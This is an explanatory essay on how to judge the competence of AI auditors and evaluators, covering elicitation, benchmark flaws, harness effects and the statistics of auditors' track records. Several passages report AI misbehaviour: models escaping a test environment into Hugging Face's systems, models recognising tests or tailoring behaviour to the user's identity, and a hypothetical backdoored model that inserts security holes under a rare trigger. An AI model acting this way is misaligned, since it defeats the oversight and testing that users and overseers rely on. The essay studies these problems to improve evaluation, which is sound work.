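# How to Tell Whether an AI Auditor Is Competent

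## What AI auditors do and what skill the work requires

AI auditors examine AI models and the companies that build them, then report conclusions that others, such as customers, insurers, regulators or the public, can rely on. The field is young and borrows from software testing, statistics, computer security and financial auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argued for rigorous outside audits of the companies with the most capable ("frontier") models. It said that such audits did not yet exist, though a growing field of less rigorous outside assessment did.

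### The basic terms

Model evaluation means testing an AI model to find out what it can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. One example is giving a model 200 graduate-level chemistry questions and counting the right answers.

An auditor checks a model or its developer against stated claims or requirements and concludes whether the claims are true or the requirements are met. For example, if a developer says its model refuses to help write malware, an auditor might test whether it refuses, check that customers get the same version that was tested, and report whether the claim is true. Most audits of models include evaluations, but an auditor checking whether a company followed its own release procedure might only need to read documents and interview people.

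Assurance means measuring and reporting whether an AI system deserves trust. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) classifies audits as one form of assurance, along with activities such as impact assessments. For example, a hospital does assurance without an audit when it studies how a diagnostic tool would affect its patients before it starts using the tool.

Groves and colleagues also sort assessors by their contracts. A first party is a company assessing itself, such as a developer's safety team testing the developer's own model. A second party has a contract with the company under assessment, like an accounting firm that a bank hires to test the bank's lending software. A third party, such as one appointed by a regulator, has no such contract. Other writers use "third party" in a looser and more common sense, for any assessor that is neither the developer nor the user of the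 system. METR, a non-profit evaluator, describes the work behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) as third-party assessment. It worked under agreements with four AI companies, so it would be a second party by Groves and colleagues' definition. Brundage and colleagues also count a paid auditor as a third party if it is independent enough.

### Who does the work

Government institutes test models before release and write guidance for others. According to Brundage and colleagues, such tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation uncovered safety problems, which the developers fixed before release. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American centre, sought comments on draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It has also started a programme that evaluates models on blind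 datasets, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Non-profit evaluators tend to specialise in what a model might do on its own. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, reviewed companies' own risk assessments, and had one researcher spend weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. Security firms bring skill in penetration testing, in which, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, testers look for unexpected failures and chain small weaknesses together. AI models can now break into systems too. OpenAI says that in July 2026 its models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

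Brundage and colleagues include accounting and law firms among potential auditors. These firms are naturally suited to examining a company's controls, records and legal duties. Academics mostly develop methods. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that extend beyond the model to the system around it, and found that nearly two-thirds proposed a new approach instead of applying an existing one.

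Auditors do different jobs even when they work on the same model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, lists several that its members give to outsiders. Some assessors re-run the company's tests to check whether they get the same results. Some review the design of the tests, or the argument that leads from the results to a claim of safety. Others run their own tests, or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. Someone who excels at attacking safeguards may be mediocre at assessing safety arguments, so any judgment of an auditor's competence should specify the job.

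### One audit, step by step

An AI auditor might have to check a developer's claim that its new model cannot give a criminal serious help with cyberattacks.

The auditor starts by turning "serious help" into something a test can measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, has a guide for outside evaluators. Its *Best Practice* (2026) asks them to define the ability precisely, note what the definition leaves out, and justify the link between test tasks and the real world. A test's construct validity is how far it measures what its users say it measures. Judging that takes knowledge of the danger as well as of measurement. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a common cyber test, the player breaks into a deliberately weak program to find hidden text. Someone who has attacked real networks can judge whether such an exercise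 tests offensive ability or merely puzzle-solving, a question the Frontier Model Forum expects reviewers to ask. An auditor without that background may use whichever public benchmark is easiest to find and precisely measure the wrong thing. Participants in a discussion that UK AISI summarised likewise complained that scores on public benchmarks do not always measure risk.

Auditors also have to decide whether to test the model alone or the finished product with its tools and filters, since the two may behave differently. According to Davis and colleagues, aerospace auditors look for a fault at the level where it arises, so they test the whole system when a fault comes from interactions between parts.

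The auditor's next task is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. A model that fails a task may succeed with a clearer prompt, better tools or more computing time to reason. The auditor therefore experiments, and needs an engineer's feel for what is limiting the model's performance. Too little effort can make a dangerous model look harmless. Tuning the prompts on the same tasks that supply the final score causes the opposite error, and the International Network ranks it among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. If an auditor tries fifty prompts, the best will do well on those particular tasks partly by luck, so its score will overstate what the model can do on others. Auditors can avoid this by splitting the tasks beforehand. With 200 tasks, an auditor following the Network's rule of thumb might use 4 for first exploration, 146 for tuning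 and 50, untouched until the end, for the reported result.

The auditor then has to interpret the results. Suppose the model fails all 50 of the reserved tasks. If those tasks are a fair, independent sample of the attacks that matter, the auditor can rule out a true success rate above roughly 6% at the usual 95% confidence, but not a rate of 3%, which may be enough for a criminal who can try a thousand times. Interpreting results therefore takes statistics, and also the patience to read transcripts, because a score can mislead in either direction. A low score may mean that the model refused tasks it could have done, or that the hosting service was running a degraded copy. A high score may come from a solution file left in the test environment. Models also sometimes behave differently when the input contains cues that they are being tested, and the Network warns that a model may have detected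 these cues even if it doesn't mention them.

An auditor can test well and still reason badly about the results. The Frontier Model Forum's list of common flaws includes treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, choosing only data that suit the conclusion, and assuming that attackers will not try simple tricks.

The fourth step is to investigate the company itself. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs, and to interview staff. METR's requirements for investigating misbehaviour by AI agents, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, are more technical. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, question staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. This work is closer to accountancy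 or law than to machine learning, and the professionals whom Groves and colleagues interviewed cited legal fluency and risk management alongside technical knowledge. The typical mistake is to assume that practice matches the documents, when a safeguard that looks sound in the design document may be switched off in the product.

Finally, the auditor states a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want the report to set out its scope, anything excluded and why, the level of assurance, and the reasoning. At the lowest of their four levels, an auditor with a few weeks and ordinary access to the model might report finding no evidence that it can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An audit at that level cannot detect abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would bring out, or anything the company deliberately hides. A sound finding becomes false if the report omits those limits, or if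 the finding stays in circulation after the developer has changed the model. This step requires judgement about how strong a conclusion the evidence supports, and the nerve to tell a client. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) sets out a protocol in which AI systems may gather evidence, but a named human with the authority to withhold the opinion must issue it.

### Competence, independence and access

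Competence is the ability to reach correct, properly qualified conclusions. Independence is freedom from pressure to reach a convenient conclusion. Access is what the developer lets the auditor see and do. Discussions of "good" auditors often conflate the three, and a published report seldom gives readers enough information to judge each one separately.

A skilled auditor who can only send prompts to a model and read its replies may be unable to reach the place where a hidden flaw would show, and so report finding no sign of one. A second auditor, with access to the model's internal workings and training data, may report the same result because they don't know where to look. If both reports describe the auditor's access, a reader can discount the first, but the second will look like stronger work.

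Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much these resources matter. They trained small neural networks as auditors, varying the size of each network, how far into the model it could see, and how many queries it could make. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different input. For estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network mattered more than access. For catching lies by four large language models, the first layer of access to the model's internals was crucial, but further layers were not. These auditors were simulated, and a human investigator might find ways around a restriction. Still, a missed flaw is weak evidence of incompetence until one knows what resources the auditor had. Real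 restrictions can be severe. In the outside investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, three researchers had six days and seven agreed questions.

Pressure can change what auditors report without changing their ability to find flaws. METR is unusually frank about this. In its four-company exercise, it let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its non-public information, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases, METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. It attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies, and it stands by its conclusions.

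The protocol in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades an audit's independence separately from the auditor's ability to detect problems. The independence grade is the lowest of three scores, which cover who controls the auditor, whether the auditor and the audited system share the same underlying technology, and how well the evidence is authenticated. If anyone has measured the auditor's detection rate, which is the share of real flaws it finds, that goes in its own entry beside the false alarm rate. The false alarm rate is essential because an auditor that flags everything will have a detection rate of 100%.

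### Firm A and Firm B

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and fears it has a dangerous hidden flaw. The model writes sound computer code in ordinary use, but it may insert security holes under some rare condition that nobody has identified. Two firms, A and B, offer to audit it. Both send staff biographies full of doctorates, famous employers and published papers. They would get the same access, and the developer has no reason to doubt either firm's independence. The developer won't be able to check their work afterwards, because it doesn't know whether the flaw exists.

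Choices like this are becoming more common and more expensive to get wrong. Goyal and colleagues cite the breaches by OpenAI's agents and a wave of lawsuits over chatbots as reasons for the growing calls for independent oversight. They see recent laws in New York City, California and the EU as signs of a move towards requiring audits and related assessments. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even an audit at their lowest level could cost $300,000 to $600,000.

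The developer might look for a credential. Certification is a formal statement that a person meets a standard, usually after training and an examination. Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, that an organisation is competent to audit, test or certify. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field set up an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier models.

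The developer would most like to know each firm's detection rate for flaws of this kind. Suppose Firm A would find the flaw eight times in ten and Firm B twice in ten, neither raises false alarms, and the developer puts the chance of a flaw at 10% before the audit. A report that no flaw was found could be worded identically by either firm, but it would lower that chance to about 2% if it came from Firm A and only to about 8% if it came from Firm B. A developer who hired Firm B would have paid for an audit and learned very little.

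## Why unsettled evaluation methods make evaluators hard to judge

Model evaluators have far fewer agreed methods than older professions such as structural engineering, where any engineer can point to a skipped load calculation as a mistake. A buyer who cannot learn an evaluation firm's detection rate may therefore have trouble judging the firm by its methods, because the buyer often can't tell whether an unusual choice is a mistake.

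### The call for a "science of evals"

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, described this problem early in *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024), where "evals" means model evaluations. It compared the development of AI evaluation with that of aviation. In a nascent field, people explore, define basic terms and have few standards, much as the first aviators worked mainly on getting planes to fly reliably. In a maturing field, companies, academics and officials agree informally on good practice. Apollo Research placed aviation at this stage from about 1920 to 1950. A mature field has formal standards, statistical estimates of confidence, and agreed consequences for any given result, as aviation had after about 1960.

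Practitioners in a mature field can say exactly what a test measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers, and whether a rerun would give the same result. They might even guarantee that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use. Model evaluators in 2024 mostly couldn't do this. Apollo Research cited a study in which small changes to prompt format moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points in some open models. It also described how Google's Gemini Ultra took the record on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from OpenAI's GPT-4 by using a new way of combining sampled answers. GPT-4 was still ahead when both models used an older method. Days later, Microsoft took the record back with a new prompting technique.

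Established researchers in AI evaluation replied the next month in the *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024). They applauded the initiative and backed its overall message, but added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". The complaint is partly fair. Apollo Research credited older benchmarks and the audits done by researchers on fairness and bias, but nearly all its examples of good method came from recent papers on language models, even though psychologists had worked on construct validity for decades. Borrowing from psychology isn't simple, though, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) discusses the difficulties of applying methods inspired by the study of cognition to general-purpose AI.

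*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws on the examples of cars, medicines and thermometers. It calls for evaluators to have testable theories, instruments that give consistent results, findings that hold outside the laboratory, and a habit of revising all of these. Early thermometers gave conflicting readings, and nobody could check them against the true temperature because thermometers were the best way to measure it. Scientists had to improve the instruments and the concept of temperature together. Someone hiring a model evaluator today is in much the same position as someone trying to pick the best thermometer maker while that work was still under way.

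### How far the field had come by late 2026

By late 2026, model evaluation was early in the maturing stage on Apollo Research's scale. Informal norms existed, and in July the International Network had finished a guide for outside evaluators, the first its ten members had agreed on. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists what members were still working out: how to test a whole system instead of a bare model, how much evaluators should disclose, and what to do first when time and money are short. They had not yet agreed on guidance about AI agents, which act over many steps and are now among the main things evaluators have to test.

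In September, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard existed for a rigorous audit. Anthropic's chief executive had just proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies to verify a slowdown in AI development.

The leading developers had not agreed on a measure either. In November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before it is trained further to be a useful assistant. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

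More access does not necessarily resolve the uncertainty. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw a great deal of confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. A client who expects a competent evaluator to give a firm answer would have judged METR less competent for honestly reporting this uncertainty.

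### Scores depend on the test setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. An AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, connects models to the games through a harness, the software that determines what a model can see, remember and do. Its standard harness is the same for every company's models.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 under the official conditions, which puzzled the company because the same model had solved longstanding problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000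 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize responded that its official scores leave out company-specific settings so that comparisons are fair, The Decoder reported. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize was publishing results both with and without those settings. The gap between the two is widest when the model has a small reasoning budget, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November, but only with company-specific settings, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Without them it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*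 (2026).

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games, run by OpenAI) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Suppose two evaluators had tested GPT-6.2 Astra for the same client, and one reported 70.3% and the other 100%. Both could have worked carefully and followed a procedure published by ARC Prize, which makes the test, so the gap would not show that either had made a mistake. The standard setup compares models through an identical, minimal interface, while the adapted setup measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The higher score, from the adapted setup, matters more to a client worried about what a model could do if misused, because OpenAI uses that setup's two settings in its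 own products.

The client can still fault an evaluator who picks the wrong setup for the question or doesn't name the setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for proclaiming the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on GPT-6 Astra's best score, 99.9%. ARC Prize, which had measured that score, declined to call the model AGI.

An evaluator's scores can also change while the models stay the same. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI rebuilt its setup for a coding test and re-ran key models. The models performed significantly better, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The earlier scores had understated what those models could do with better tools and higher limits.

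### A trusted test can be wrong

SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that Epoch AI was running, had an excellent reputation. Each problem comes from a real bug report in open-source software, and the model must repair the code without seeing the tests used to grade it. OpenAI created this version in 2024 because the original contained unfair problems. Three software developers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Developers of leading models then routinely reported their scores on it.

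Some problems were still bad, and Epoch AI had put the error rate at 5–10%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a closer review of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole test.

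The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case the grading code looked for a function named "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail. Other tests checked for features nobody had asked the model to add.

If a model could not legitimately pass any of those 82 problems, its highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so the remaining failures were weak evidence about the models' ability. Higher scores could be suspect too. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found signs that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all seen some of the problems or solutions in training.

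OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new test's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The reviewers disagreed on the exact number. AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks out of 731, while a panel of engineers, five to a task, counted 249. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

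In January 2026, an evaluator who relied on SWE-bench Verified would have looked competent, because the test had expert review, wide use and the backing of a leading developer. An evaluator who rightly refused to use it might have looked eccentric. A bad choice of test also doesn't prove that someone is incompetent. OpenAI's staff knew the faults of the old test better than almost anyone, yet they recommended a successor and then had to withdraw their recommendation.

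### Models may react to the tester

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, evaluators at the company and at two outside organisations reported that it often recognised tests, according to Fortune (2025). The evaluators described one of those tests as "somewhat clumsy". The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a broader study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, in which researchers found that leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

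Recognising a test can shift a model's behaviour in different directions. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied an open model, Qwen3-32B, on a set of safety prompts. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of instruction-following. An evaluator who only counts how often a model mentions being tested would miss this effect.

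In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, published a study of whether models also adapt to the person asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues assembled 280 user identities in four groups of 70. The first group was well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers. The second paired the first group's employers with made-up names. The other two were celebrities from outside AI and fictional members of the American public. The researchers put each user's name, email address and occupation where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, would ordinarily find such details. For each task, they gave Claude the same 100 or so items under every identity.

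Claude was given four tasks, none of which had anything to do with the user's identity. It chose an action in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was that it would really act that way. It also estimated its chances of solving very hard questions, graded an AI's answers from 1 to 10, and responded to requests that might be harmful.

Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident about its own conduct with the well-known AI figures than with ordinary users, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the hard questions. It graded 0.11 points lower. It also reasoned before answering more often, by 4 points on the dilemmas and 10 points on the borderline requests. These average shifts are small, but some individuals got much larger ones. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5 points less confident on the dilemmas and 7.3 points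 less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. The researchers stress that the results imply nothing about the people named. Across 24 models from six families, Askell's identity lowered stated confidence in 22, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

An evaluator doesn't have to be famous to cause this effect. When the team repeated the exercise on another model, GLM-5.2, the second-largest overall shift came from a fictional person with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. That person ranked only 37th on Claude, so a single simple rule can't correct for the effect.

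Evaluators could once look for signs of the reaction in a model's written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned who the user was in 30% of the reasoning the team examined, and GLM-4.6 did so in 64%. The newest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

The study does not justify throwing out existing test results. Most of the prompts asked for judgements and self-estimates, and did not test performance on critical work. The team saw no effect in small pilot runs on more objective questions, such as whether a transcript showed a model cheating. A shift of 1.4 points would also be too small to distinguish from noise in most evaluations.

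Unsettled evaluation methods make evaluators harder to compare. If a famous laboratory and an unknown firm run the same test from their own accounts and get different answers, the model may have responded to who they were. If a model recognised a test and behaved well, a careful evaluator and a careless one would also get the same reassuring transcripts. Anthropic researchers acknowledged on the company's alignment blog in 2026 that models' failure rates might differ partly because the researchers had not found the setup most likely to make each model fail.

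Experts disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find ways to sample a model's behaviour without the model detecting that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. A client therefore can't judge a firm simply by asking whether it uses the accepted method.

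### Methods expire, and some experience expires with them

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and six months later a model had nearly completed it. On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, the leading score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Weidinger and colleagues observed that people now build benchmarks expecting them to lose much of their value within months. Once every strong model gets nearly everything right, the test can't separate them, and experience in running it is worth little. METR's staff have the same trouble with their own tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in November 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

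Elicitation skills also go out of date. In 2023, an evaluator could gain a lot by wording the prompt well, such as by telling the model to reason step by step. One group reported better answers after offering a model a large tip. By July 2026, OpenAI was training its models to reason privately before answering, and the big gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from noticing that the harness was deleting that reasoning. An evaluator with an excellent record from 2023 might have spent a week rewording the prompt instead of checking the harness.

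Other skills last longer, such as reading a model's attempts at a task, which good evaluators have always done. OpenAI's staff found the problem by reading the model's attempts at the games. ARC Prize's staff had also read an earlier model's attempts and analysed its shortcomings, but OpenAI's staff went on to ask whether the harness was causing some of them. They knew how their own models were meant to run and had a commercial reason to look for a higher score, while an outside evaluator may have neither that knowledge nor that incentive.

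The expertise required also changes as developers change how they work. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. A team that matched a developer's staff two years ago may have gaps today. Besides asking about years of experience, a client should ask which models the firm has tested and how recently.

### Why one report cannot separate a weak model from a weak evaluator

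A simple equation shows how these difficulties combine:

**reported score = true ability − elicitation shortfall + test error + chance**

True ability is the share of the relevant tasks that the model could do at its best. The elicitation shortfall is the part of that ability that the evaluator fails to bring out, because the setup is poor or the model is holding back. Test error is distortion from the test itself. It is negative when the test rejects correct answers and positive when the model has memorised the solutions. Chance covers which tasks the evaluator happened to use and how the model happened to respond.

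Suppose a firm reports that a model completed 40 out of 100 hacking tasks. The model's true ability might be 42%, with a shortfall of 2 points and no other error. It might also be 75%, with a shortfall of 30 points, a test error of −8 points and 3 points of good luck. The client can't work out the true ability, shortfall, test error and luck from the 40% score alone.

A larger test reduces only the error due to chance. With 100 independent tasks, the usual 95% margin for chance is about 10 percentage points either way, and with 10,000 it is about 1 point. An evaluator who ran all 10,000 with the wrong settings would still get a wrong answer, despite the smaller margin.

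The effect on judging the evaluator is easiest to see in a stripped-down case. Leave out test error and chance, and suppose that a model is either strong or weak and an evaluator is either good or poor. The reported scores would be:

| | Good evaluator (no shortfall) | Poor evaluator (30-point shortfall) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model (true ability 70%) | 70% | 40% |
| Weak model (true ability 40%) | 40% | 10% |

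If all four combinations are equally likely, a report of 40% means that either a good evaluator tested a weak model or a poor evaluator tested a strong one. The chance that the evaluator is poor is still one in two, as it was before the report.

To judge an evaluator, the client needs information from outside the evaluator's report. OpenAI doubted the 7.8% score because it already knew GPT-5.6 Sol could do harder things. Its rerun on the public games showed that the standard setup had missed roughly 25 points of ability, aside from any difference due to chance. An organiser who plants a flaw in a model knows the right answer in advance, and a second evaluator can at least expose a gap.

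High scores are easier to trust than low ones. If a model breaks into a well-secured test network and the evaluator can rule out leaked solutions, the model has the ability, even if the evaluator was clumsy. If the model fails, the evaluator may have tested it badly. An auditor's most valuable conclusion is often that a model can't do something dangerous or doesn't have a particular flaw, but these conclusions are the least useful for judging the auditor's competence.

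### Standards that some evaluators plainly fail

The researchers who accused Apollo Research of reinventing the wheel were right that older disciplines have useful rules. A client can still apply many of these rules without knowing the model's true ability.

Some claims can be rejected immediately on statistical grounds. Suppose an evaluator tests two models on 20 tasks each, gets scores of 12 and 14, and claims that the second is more capable. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its standard error is about 15, so two equal models could easily differ this much by luck. An evaluator who doesn't know this is not competent to compare models, however unsettled the rest of the field may be. Zhong and colleagues did the equivalent work properly by giving every identity the same items, measuring how much ordinary users' results varied, and correcting for the differences that luck produces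 when someone makes many comparisons.

In psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities, a measurement is reliable if repeating it under conditions that differ only in irrelevant ways gives much the same result. Apollo Research cited an Anthropic post reporting that trivial changes, such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A), could change a score by about 5 points. So if an evaluator used a single format and drew a conclusion from a 2-point difference, a client can spot the error from the report alone.

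Software testers have long insisted on controlled conditions and a record of every change. Epoch AI publishes its prompts, tools, limits and excluded problems, along with a dated history of revisions. It also deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution, and cuts off network access. An evaluator who left the answers within the model's reach and reported the score as a measure of skill would have no excuse. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes how the center checked its setup before using it, by reproducing a score that OpenAI had published for GPT-5.4. The test later turned out to be badly flawed, but a firm that can't reproduce a known result has a problem however good or bad the test is.

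Checks like these can expose a bad evaluator, but they are much less useful for identifying the best one. ARC Prize had a documented policy, open testing code and the same conditions for every company, but its standard setup still failed to show most of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do on the public games.

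## What an auditor's past results can and cannot show

A buyer who can't judge an auditor's methods can ask about its past results instead. People choose roofers this way, and it works fairly well because a roofer's customers find out if the roof leaks. But someone who buys an AI audit may never find out whether the auditor missed anything.

### A service that buyers can't judge even after paying

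Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Clothes are search goods, because a shopper can inspect them in the shop. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't readily judge even after using them. Repairs are the typical example. A driver whose car runs again knows the problem is gone, but not whether the mechanic needed to replace the part, or even did replace it.

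*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) lists three ways a seller can exploit the buyer's ignorance, and an AI auditor could use all of them. The auditor would be undertreating if it spent two days running public benchmarks on a model that needed weeks of elicitation. It would be overtreating if it spent six weeks testing for a danger that one day's work could have ruled out. It would be overcharging if it billed for expert hours that no expert worked.

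Undertreatment is harder to notice in an audit than in a car repair, where the car still won't start if the mechanic does too little. An auditor who does too little gives the client a clean report, which is also what a thorough auditor would have delivered if the model were sound.

Most of this theory is about cheating. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside differences in experts' ability, which may be the bigger worry for AI audits. An honest auditor can miss a flaw while believing that the work was thorough.

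Repeat business doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, ran a laboratory market with 936 participants. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, as some versions did, had little effect on the market's efficiency, whereas making sellers liable for inadequate treatment had a large effect. The buyers at least learned whether each treatment had worked, which audit clients often don't. The sellers always knew what the buyer needed, though, so the experiment shows that reputation did little to restrain cheating but doesn't show whether it helps buyers find skilled sellers.

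### Clients rely on names and networks

In July 2026, Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, published *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, which contains interviews with people who run or work in assurance firms. Shea Brown, who founded the audit firm BABL AI, sympathised with clients, saying "They can't really tell who's legitimate". Brown said that people's LinkedIn profiles sound amazing but don't show whether they have ever done the work. According to Fathom, the field relies on reputation and personal networks, and a very large company that needs an evaluation calls one of a few recognised names.

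A client who obtains a firm's past results may still struggle to use them. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she helps clients define "good" in every engagement. If each client has its own definition, ten passes from one firm and ten from another don't measure the same thing. The interviewees sell assurance services and would gain from the accreditation Brown wants, but their account of how clients choose is easier to believe because it also makes their own trade look bad.

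Poor work can still hurt an auditor's reputation, and therefore its business, once the public hears about it. *Reputation effects in the market of certifiers* used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron, as a natural experiment. Auditors with worse signals of quality lost business afterwards, even though the companies they audited were the ones who paid them.

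Buyers seem to want a track record when they can get one. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) asked 17 members of company audit committees, which oversee a company's financial auditors, to choose between pairs of imaginary audit teams. The share of correct opinions in a team's last ten audits influenced their choices more than the team's experience, procedures or inspection record. How well the team communicated mattered almost as much. Real AI auditors rarely have a verified figure like this, and ten audits would be too few to mean much.

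### A perfect record can come from doing nothing

Doxey and colleagues discuss an auditor who does no work and signs a standard clean opinion every time. Serious errors in the accounts of listed companies are rare, so this auditor will usually be right.

The same trick would work with AI models. If a share *p* of models have a serious flaw, an auditor who passes all of them has this chance of being right *n* times running:

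**chance of a perfect record = (1 − p)ⁿ**

If 5% of models are flawed, an auditor that passes every model without checking it has about a 60% chance of a perfect record over 10 audits and about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) over 20. It would take 59 audits for that chance to fall below 5%.

An auditor who does some work, with a detection rate *d* and no false alarms, errs only when a model is flawed and the flaw escapes, so the formula becomes:

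**chance of a perfect record = (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ**

| Detection rate | Chance of a perfect record over 20 audits, 5% of models flawed |
|---|---|
| 0% (no work) | 36% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 82% |

Suppose a buyer thinks a firm is equally likely to have a detection rate of 80%, like Firm A in the earlier example, or 20%, like Firm B. A perfect record over 20 audits should raise the buyer's confidence that the rate is 80% from 50% to only about 65%. If the two possible rates are 80% and 60%, the same record should raise it to only 55%.

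Buyers can also read too much into a failure. An auditor with an 80% detection rate has an 18% chance of at least one miss in those 20 audits, so a buyer who rejects every firm with a known miss will reject some good ones.

### How many flaws it takes to tell two auditors apart

Sound models reveal nothing about an auditor's detection rate, so a buyer who wants to compare two auditors has to count only the flawed ones. Statisticians have a standard formula for the number needed. Let *d₁* and *d₂* be the two detection rates and *d̄* their average:

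**n = [1.96 × √(2d̄(1 − d̄)) + 0.84 × √(d₁(1 − d₁) + d₂(1 − d₂))]² ÷ (d₁ − d₂)²**

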